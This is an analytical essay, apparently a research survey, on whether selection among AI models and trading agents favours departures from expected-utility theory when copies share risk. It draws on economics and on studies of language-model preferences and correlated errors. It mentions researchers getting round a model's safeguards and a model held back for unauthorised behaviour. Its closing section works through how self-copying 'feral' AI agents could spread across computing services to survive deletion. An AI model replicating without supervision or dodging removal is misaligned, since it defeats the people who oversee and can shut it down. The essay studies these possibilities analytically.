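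In one example, an assistant can ask its user for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extreme one. Asking earns 1 for certain. The moderate answer earns 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise, while the extreme answer earns 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 100 otherwise. The moderate answer has the highest expected reward, 7 compared with 4.5 for the extreme answer. But with one round left and a budget of 10, the assistant can lose at most 10. The expected rewards become 1 for asking, 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the extreme answer, so it gives the extreme answer. Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 would not change this. Jarne Ornia and colleagues recommend rewarding a safe alternative instead, which works only if some action avoids the bad outcome.

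Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tried a similar problem on five language models. The model starts with $1 and in each round chooses either a certain $1 or a coin toss that wins or loses $10. The game ends if its money runs out. With three rounds, tossing the coin first gives expected final wealth of about $6.88, against $6.50 for taking the certain dollar first. The three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, all chose the coin toss, but they chose the certain dollar when told to answer quickly. The other two models also chose the certain dollar. With ten rounds, where the certain dollar is the better start, all five chose it. The researchers present this as an illustration without statistical weight. The prompt also told the models to maximise expected returns, so their answers show whether they could solve the problem, not their risk preferences.

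All of this is consistent with expected-utility maximisation. The agent maximises the expected value of its total limited reward, and the rules of the game determine whether it is cautious or bold. An agent with its own budget is indifferent between a risk that its copies share and an independent risk with the same odds. If many copies drew on one budget, shared losses would be more likely to exhaust it, so the best policy would favour independent risks. That policy would still maximise expected utility over the pooled total, but not, in general, over each copy's own results. An agent's caution when its resources run low is therefore not evidence that its training penalised shared risk.

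### The preferences that language models show

A model's training objective isn't enough to establish its preferences, so one has to test its choices. Levine notes that an agent trained to maximise a reward often doesn't adopt that reward as its utility function, especially in conditions unlike those of its training. He cites Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* and experiments by Langosco and colleagues on goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained agent remains competent in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. A model trained on the logarithm may likewise mix its methods on mathematics problems without taking shared risk into account anywhere else.

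*Utility Engineering* (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. It fitted a utility function to each model's choices, allowing for some randomness. Preference cycles were rarer in larger models and made up less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest. The study also compared the utility that a model assigned to a lottery with the average utility of the lottery's outcomes. The gap was smaller in more capable models, even when the lottery was a future event, such as an election, whose probabilities the model had to estimate.

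In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of language models on each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't.

However, the independence questions included an instruction to maximise monetary gain. In one example, the model chooses between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. A model can pass by following the instruction and recognising that 30 is more than 20, so passing is little evidence of what it would choose without the instruction. Tak and colleagues do report that reasoning models tend to maximise expected money in later tasks that set no goal. One would expect this from training on expected reward, but a model could also have learned it from textbooks.

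These preferences also depend heavily on the prompt. When Tak and colleagues told models to act as if they felt mild fear, the models never chose to gamble. A utility function fitted to a model's answers may therefore describe the role the prompt assigned more than any lasting preference.

In another of their tests, most of the models nearly always chose an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls over one with an unknown mix. Selection favours a similar preference in Sadowski and Sarver's model, because the unknown mix is a risk that everyone shares. But only red balls won in this test, so a model that assigned red a low probability in the unknown urn would make the same choice and still maximise expected utility. The choice would show a violation only if the model also preferred the known urn when black balls won. The models may simply have learned this preference from human writing,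 which contains many examples of it.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that the models it tested largely satisfy its six axioms and do worst on the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This axiom requires that adding a third option to a menu not change how the agent ranks the first two. Despite its name, it is different from the independence axiom, which involves mixing lotteries. Failing it is therefore not evidence that selection has produced the violations discussed here.

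Random errors also complicate tests of independence. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) discusses earlier work which shows that an expected-utility maximiser who sometimes errs can appear to make Allais's reversal. Suppose an agent prefers a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million but occasionally errs, so it chooses the certain million 88% of the time. Cutting both chances to a tenth gives a choice between a 10% chance of $1 million and a 9% chance of $5 million, and also cuts the difference in expected utility to a tenth. Under a standard model of random choice, the agent then picks the 10% chance of $1 million only about 55% of the time. In about 40% of trials it makes Allais's reversal, choosing the certain million and then the 9% chance of $5 million, and in fewer than 7% it makes the opposite one, although its underlying preferences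 satisfy independence. Language models usually sample their answers, so comparing single answers can wrongly suggest that their preferences violate independence.

Developers could also train models to satisfy the axioms directly. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes measuring how far a model's choices are from any consistent set of beliefs and preferences, and penalising that distance during training. This requires no human labels because it uses only the model's own answers. Such training would select for expected-utility maximisation more directly than removing exploitable agents does. However, Andrews stresses that a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible goals.

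Such a penalty could also conflict with training that rewards variety. The check treats a batch of answers as the choices of one agent. If a model follows one consistent set of preferences in some samples and another in the rest, the batch can fail even though each group of samples would pass by itself. A developer would have to decide whether each sample or the whole batch should be consistent.

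None of these studies varies whether a model's copies share a risk. A direct test, analogous to the laser experiment with people, would offer a model two options with identical odds and tell it that one draw decides the result for all its copies under the first option, while each copy gets its own draw under the second. Comparing models trained on expected reward with models trained on the logarithm would then show whether the training objective affects their attitude to shared risk outside the tasks they trained on.

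## Selection among deployed AI systems and in markets

After training, a model's policy can spread because developers release it, customers run more copies of it, or the agents that follow it make money. Competition among policies resembles the running example only if copies of a variant fail together and each good or bad period multiplies the number of copies that carry the policy forward by some factor.

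### How often language models fail together

Copies of one model share all their weights, so they share any flaw in them, but researchers have mostly measured how often different models make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. On the first leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% for random picks. On the second, they did so 60% of the time, compared with a third for random picks.

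Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. Two related Meta models chose the same wrong option 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99% of their joint errors, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. More accurate models also made more similar errors, after allowing for company and architecture. A customer who always switches to the most accurate model may therefore be moving towards models that make the same mistakes as other customers' models.

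Results from 2026 are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) ran a smaller test, comparing GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 hard science questions. All four models got six of them wrong. It also tested whether GPT-4.1 and a Claude model tended to choose the same wrong option, but with only 12 such cases the result was not statistically significant.

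These percentages measure how similar two models' answers are when both are wrong. They are not the correlation ρ in Schreiber's formula, which depends on how often both models are wrong. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of questions, independently of each other, but always choose the same wrong option on the 1% that both miss. Their agreement when both are wrong is 100%, yet their failures are uncorrelated. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead divides the number of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong, which gives about 5% in this example.

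The Colombian results do show that models fail on the same questions. All 15 models failed on 1.6% of questions, and at least one was right on each of the other 98.4%. If their errors were independent, the models would have to be wrong on at least three quarters of the questions on average to fail together that often.

Even a perfect measure of joint errors on a benchmark would not show how much risk deployed copies share, because a benchmark gives every model the same question and deployed copies mostly work on different ones. Suppose a model misreads a certain kind of contract, and about 5% of its 10,000 copies receive one each week. Around 500 copies fail every week, so the variant's total output is lower but hardly varies, and the flaw creates almost no shared risk. If the same contracts all arrived in one week out of twenty, all 10,000 copies would fail in that week, and the shared risk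 would be large. So ρ depends on when difficult inputs arrive as well as on the weights, and none of these studies measures that timing.

In hiring, one input does reach many models. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each ranked the same applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have got none. Some of the difference is harmless, since good judges would also agree about the weakest applicants.

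Hedging requires copies to behave differently, and language models may be poor at this. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports that when players have no incentive to agree or disagree, language models' choices are much more alike than people's. Kim and colleagues also cite Wu and others (2024), who found that the code a language model writes varies less than the code it learned from. Raising the sampling temperature, the setting that controls randomness, didn't fix this. Giving each copy its own random numbers is therefore necessary for hedging but may not be enough.

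### A model withdrawn everywhere at once

In June 2026 one event stopped every copy of a model (dates from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, though Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. Running Fable 5 sessions ended with an error, and new sessions used the user's default model or the older Opus 4.8, according to the Estonian news report *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (am.ee, 2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

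This was a shared risk in the strict sense, because a single event reduced every copy's output to zero and no copy could have escaped by luck. A customer that relied only on Fable 5 lost all its copies at once, however many it was running.

However, the copies had not malfunctioned. The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says that in its own tests several less capable models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Those models stayed available. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) also says that the order did not affect Anthropic's other models. The order's legal scope therefore determined which systems the shock affected, so we can't use it as evidence that shared weights cause shared errors. We also can't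 tell from one case how often such events happen.

It also had little selective effect. In the growth model, a variant dies out if it has no successors in a single period. But Anthropic still had the weights and could start new copies as soon as the order ended. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company later released updates to both models. Stored weights are rather like the dormant seeds in Cohen's model, which survive a year in which every growing plant dies. A variant with a backup loses some revenue and customers during a period of zero output, which is a much smaller loss than the growth model implies.

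The case does suggest another way for risk to become shared, which is that a regulator or developer may withdraw a whole model after one copy causes a bad incident. If each of 10,000 copies independently has a one-in-a-million chance per week of causing an incident serious enough for a recall, the model faces about a 1% chance of withdrawal each week. Running more copies raises that chance.

### What developers and customers select

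Developers make many of their choices before a model has any users. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but OpenAI weighed this against unauthorised behaviour and decided the model did not meet its standard. Earlier, OpenAI had held back a large training run until new safety and security requirements were in place. Developers can therefore eliminate a variant because of how they expect it to behave, even if it has not lost to other variants.

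Customers choose on different evidence. For example, a business may try two models for a few weeks and keep the one that completed more jobs. If it considers only which model did better, and not by how much, it is selecting by rank. Selection by rank favours policy K over S and even over I, as the discussion of training procedures showed.

How much of a policy passes to the next round depends on whether customers copy an existing model or move to a new one. When a customer runs more copies of a model, each copy has the same weights and therefore the same policy. When a developer builds a new generation, it often trains new weights from the start. Some data, methods and tests carry over, but the attitude to risk may not. Once a customer moves to the new model, its policy replaces the old one, and the old policy's growth rate no longer matters.

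There are also few rounds of this kind. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the delay is substantial because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At one generation every three months, ten rounds would take two and a half years. In the running example, ten periods were too few to tell the variants apart reliably. Developers would replace the policies when differences in growth rate of that size had barely begun to show.

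### Natural selection or domestication

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI systems because they meet Richard Lewontin's three conditions for it: variation, inheritance and differences in success. He concluded that competition between companies and between countries will favour systems that are deceptive, power-seeking and only weakly bound by moral rules, because such systems will spread fastest.

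Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that the conclusion follows. The conditions don't specify what does the selecting. Dog breeding meets them too, and it has produced many gentle and obedient animals, because breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. On this view AI systems are domesticated, because people control which of them leave successors. Domesticated systems aren't necessarily safe, since some breeders want fighting dogs and an army may want lethal machines.

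Boudry and Friederich also point to differences in how inheritance works. Companies borrow ideas from their competitors, which mixes lines of descent, and engineers can replace a design outright instead of changing it gradually. Both make it harder for small advantages to build up over generations.

The dispute is about selfishness, but the reply applies equally to attitudes to risk. A selector that understands the difference between shared and independent risk can act on that difference before selection reveals it. An operator that must fill 10,000 positions with copies following either I or K, and is at all averse to risk in the total, will choose I immediately, even though each copy faces the same lottery under both. If the operator would give up some expected return to get I, it will instruct its copies to accept trades that look like pure losses when judged by each copy's results. Foresight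 can thus produce the same violations as selection, even though the operator maximises expected utility over the total.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) aims to control how often individually accurate predictors make errors together. An operator can also hedge by spreading its work over several developers' models, so that no single variant has to randomise. How well this works depends on how correlated the models' results are. If m models are equally risky and the results of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average result is ρ + (1 − ρ)/m times the variance of one model's result. With ρ = 0.5, ten models still have 55% of the variance of a single model, and adding more cannot bring it below half.

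An operator may reasonably decide not to select for lower correlation. Correlation alone doesn't change the average number of errors, so for an operator that cares only about that average, I and K are equally good, and selecting for lower correlation would waste money. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, examine common objections to using one algorithm for every decision in a domain such as hiring or lending, and conclude that some fail and the others are not decisive.

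Selectors who care about shared failure can also miss it. A ten-week trial will miss the earlier example of a flaw with a 1% chance each week of stopping every copy about nine times in ten. Running 10,000 copies instead of ten doesn't help, because the flaw affects all copies at once and the trial still observes only ten independent weeks. A developer that measures the failure rate per copy could collect 100,000 error-free weeks of work and become confident without good reason.

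Boudry and Friederich give examples in which competition has favoured safety. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed failures in the airline's security and contributed to its bankruptcy. But they concede that AI is harder to regulate than aviation or nuclear power, because it has more uses, and therefore more ways to fail, and engineers understand less about how it works. They compare developers to traditional plant breeders, who knew nothing of DNA and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident. Developers and breeders reject the flaws they can see, but a rare shared failure is hard to detect before it happens.

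### The Kelly rule and selection by wealth

Trading agents undergo selection even when no developer judges them, because the profitable ones have more money to trade with. The Kelly rule sets the stake that makes wealth grow fastest.

Suppose an agent can repeatedly bet at even odds and wins with probability 0.6. If it stakes a fraction f of its wealth each time, a win multiplies its wealth by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f. The long-run growth rate is

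0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f),

which is highest at f = 0.2.

| Stake | Average factor per bet | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of wealth | 1.04 | about 1.020 |
| 50% of wealth | 1.10 | about 0.967 |
| all of it | 1.20 | 0 |

After 100 bets with the typical 60 wins, the agent that stakes 20% has about 7.5 times its original wealth. The one that stakes 50% has about a thirtieth of its original wealth, even though its average return on each bet is higher.

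A lone investor who follows the Kelly rule has logarithmic utility and satisfies every axiom of expected-utility theory, as the debate over ergodicity economics showed. Selection for this rule would therefore favour one kind of expected-utility maximiser.

### Beliefs, patience and survival

In a full market model, even this advantage of logarithmic utility can disappear. The comparison above assumes that every agent reinvests all its winnings. Real traders also decide how much to spend, and one that dislikes risk may make up for lower returns by spending less. For an AI trading agent, spending would be the money its owner withdraws from the account.

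In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) study complete markets, where traders can buy and sell a claim on every possible event. The outcome in such a market is Pareto-optimal, meaning that nobody can gain unless someone else loses. Blume and Easley show that a trader's survival then depends entirely on its beliefs and its discount factor, which measures its patience.

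One can see why from the condition that a Pareto-optimal outcome has to satisfy. Let trader i have discount factor β_i, assign probability π_i to the events observed up to period t, and get the extra utility u_i′ from one more unit of spending. For any two traders i and j,

u_j′ / u_i′ = constant × (β_i / β_j)^t × (π_i / π_j).

Suppose i and j are equally patient, but i correctly believes that some event has a 60% chance in each period, while j believes it has a 50% chance. As evidence accumulates, π_i/π_j, the probability of the history under i's beliefs relative to j's, grows by about 2% per period on average. The ratio u_j′/u_i′ must grow with it. If the economy's total output is limited, i's spending is limited too, so u_i′ cannot fall towards zero. Therefore u_j′ must rise without limit, which means that j's spending shrinks towards zero.

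A more patient trader can outlast one with more accurate beliefs. If j's discount factor is 0.99 and i's is 0.96, the first ratio shrinks by about 3% per period, faster than the second grows, so j survives with the wrong beliefs and i vanishes with the right ones. If the two have the same beliefs and the same patience, the right-hand side never changes, so neither vanishes. Their attitudes to risk, given by the shape of their utility functions, affect how much each spends in good and bad times but not who survives.

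Blume and Easley find that, among traders who learn from experience, the market favours those who use Bayes' rule and start with some belief in the truth, and selects among them according to how many parameters they have to learn. In later work, they show that a trader can meet the conditions that earlier papers had found necessary for survival and still vanish.

When markets are incomplete, traders cannot bet on some events. The shape of the utility function can then affect who survives, and traders with worse beliefs can outlast those with better ones. For example, a trader who wrongly expects hard times, and so saves more, may accumulate the wealth if no available security lets a better-informed trader profit from that mistake. Markets for the risks that AI agents share are very unlikely to be complete, since few people sell insurance against undiscovered flaws in a particular model.

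### Investors who do not maximise expected utility

Blume and Easley's result for complete markets compares traders who all maximise expected utility, so it can't show whether the market would remove anyone who didn't. Economists have studied that mostly with recursive preferences, also named after Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin. An agent with these preferences values its situation at

V = [(1 − β)c^(1 − 1/ψ) + βm^(1 − 1/ψ)]^(1/(1 − 1/ψ)), where m = (E[V_next^(1 − γ)])^(1/(1 − γ)).

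Here c is current spending, and m is the certain value that the agent would accept in place of its uncertain future. The coefficient γ measures the agent's aversion to risk, and ψ measures how readily it shifts spending from one period to another. Ordinary expected utility requires γ to equal 1/ψ, so a single parameter sets both, but recursive preferences let them vary independently.

Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, analyses an economy with two types of agent that have recursive preferences and differ in their beliefs. When risk aversion (γ) exceeds the inverse of the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (1/ψ), the agents with less accurate beliefs either survive alongside the others or come to dominate, for a broad range of plausible parameter values. QuantEcon's lecture on the paper, *Survival and Long-Run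 Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, contrasts this with the classical result that markets drive out agents with inaccurate beliefs.

Borovička attributes the outcome to how risk sharing, speculation and saving interact. A type that is too optimistic about a risky asset loses by betting on its mistaken beliefs, but it also holds more of the asset and so collects more of the extra return that the market pays for bearing risk. If ψ is high, it also saves more because it expects good returns. The gains from the extra return and saving can exceed the betting losses.

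*Wealth Dynamics and Asset Prices with Recursive Preferences and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Rieger, 2018) adds a borrowing limit, which makes the market incomplete. Agents with inaccurate expectations survive in this numerical model too.

These papers show that investors can depart from expected utility and stay in the market, but not that the market favours the departure. Both types of investor in Borovička's economy have recursive preferences, so there is no expected-utility maximiser for either to displace. A test would need traders who have the same beliefs and patience but differ in whether they maximise expected utility.

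The departure also differs from the one that shared risk produces. An agent with recursive preferences ranks lotteries that all resolve on the same date by an expected value, the average of V^(1 − γ), so its choices among them satisfy independence. It departs from expected utility because it cares when it learns the outcome. It may prefer to find out its future income today instead of next year, even if it can't use the information. These preferences don't make it treat a risk that other agents share differently from a private one with the same odds.

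### When competition favours the violations

Selection by wealth favours the original violations if many copies trade from one fund. Suppose 10,000 copies of an agent each manage an equal share of the fund and can bet at even odds with a 60% chance of winning. After every round, the fund pools the money and divides it equally again.

If the copies place separate bets, each should stake everything. About 6,000 double their money and 4,000 lose it all, so the fund grows by a factor of about 1.2 every round. If the copies all bet on the same event, each should stake only 20%, because staking everything would ruin the fund at the first loss. A single copy faces the same odds in both cases, so no utility function over its own winnings can strictly prefer staking everything in the first case and 20% in the second. Funds whose agents made this distinction would outgrow the others.

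This result depends on the copies pooling their money. If each copy kept its own account and staked everything on separate bets, fewer than one in 25,000 would have any money left after 20 rounds. Over a long enough run, a finite number of copies with separate accounts does best if each stakes 20%, whether their risks are shared or independent. The favoured copies then act like ordinary investors with logarithmic utility.

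Agents might also copy themselves without human supervision. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that such agents, if they competed for computing power and money, would undergo something close to natural selection. They call this "going feral", after domestic animals that escape and breed in the wild. Each copy would inherit its policy, and the agents could go through many rounds of selection quickly.

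Suppose these agents can run on either of two computing services. In a random 10% of periods, the first service finds and deletes every such agent it hosts, and in a different 10% the second service does. Each surviving copy leaves 2.1 successors on the first service, which is cheaper, and 2 on the second. The first service is better for a single copy, since it offers the same chance of survival and more successors. But a variant that always uses the first service will die out the first time that service deletes its agents. A variant whose copies each choose a service at random every period, with equal probability, grows in the long run by a factor of about 1.78 per period. Selection favours this variant because some of its copies use the second service, even though each of those copies accepts a stochastically dominated lottery.

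These deletions are sudden, so the advantage of hedging remains even if copies reproduce continuously, as with the disasters in Robatto and Szentes's model. But feral agents might not stay subject to blind selection for long. Boudry and Friederich expect highly capable systems to plan their own successors. A system that understood the danger of deletion could divide its copies between the two services from the start, without any variant having to die out first.
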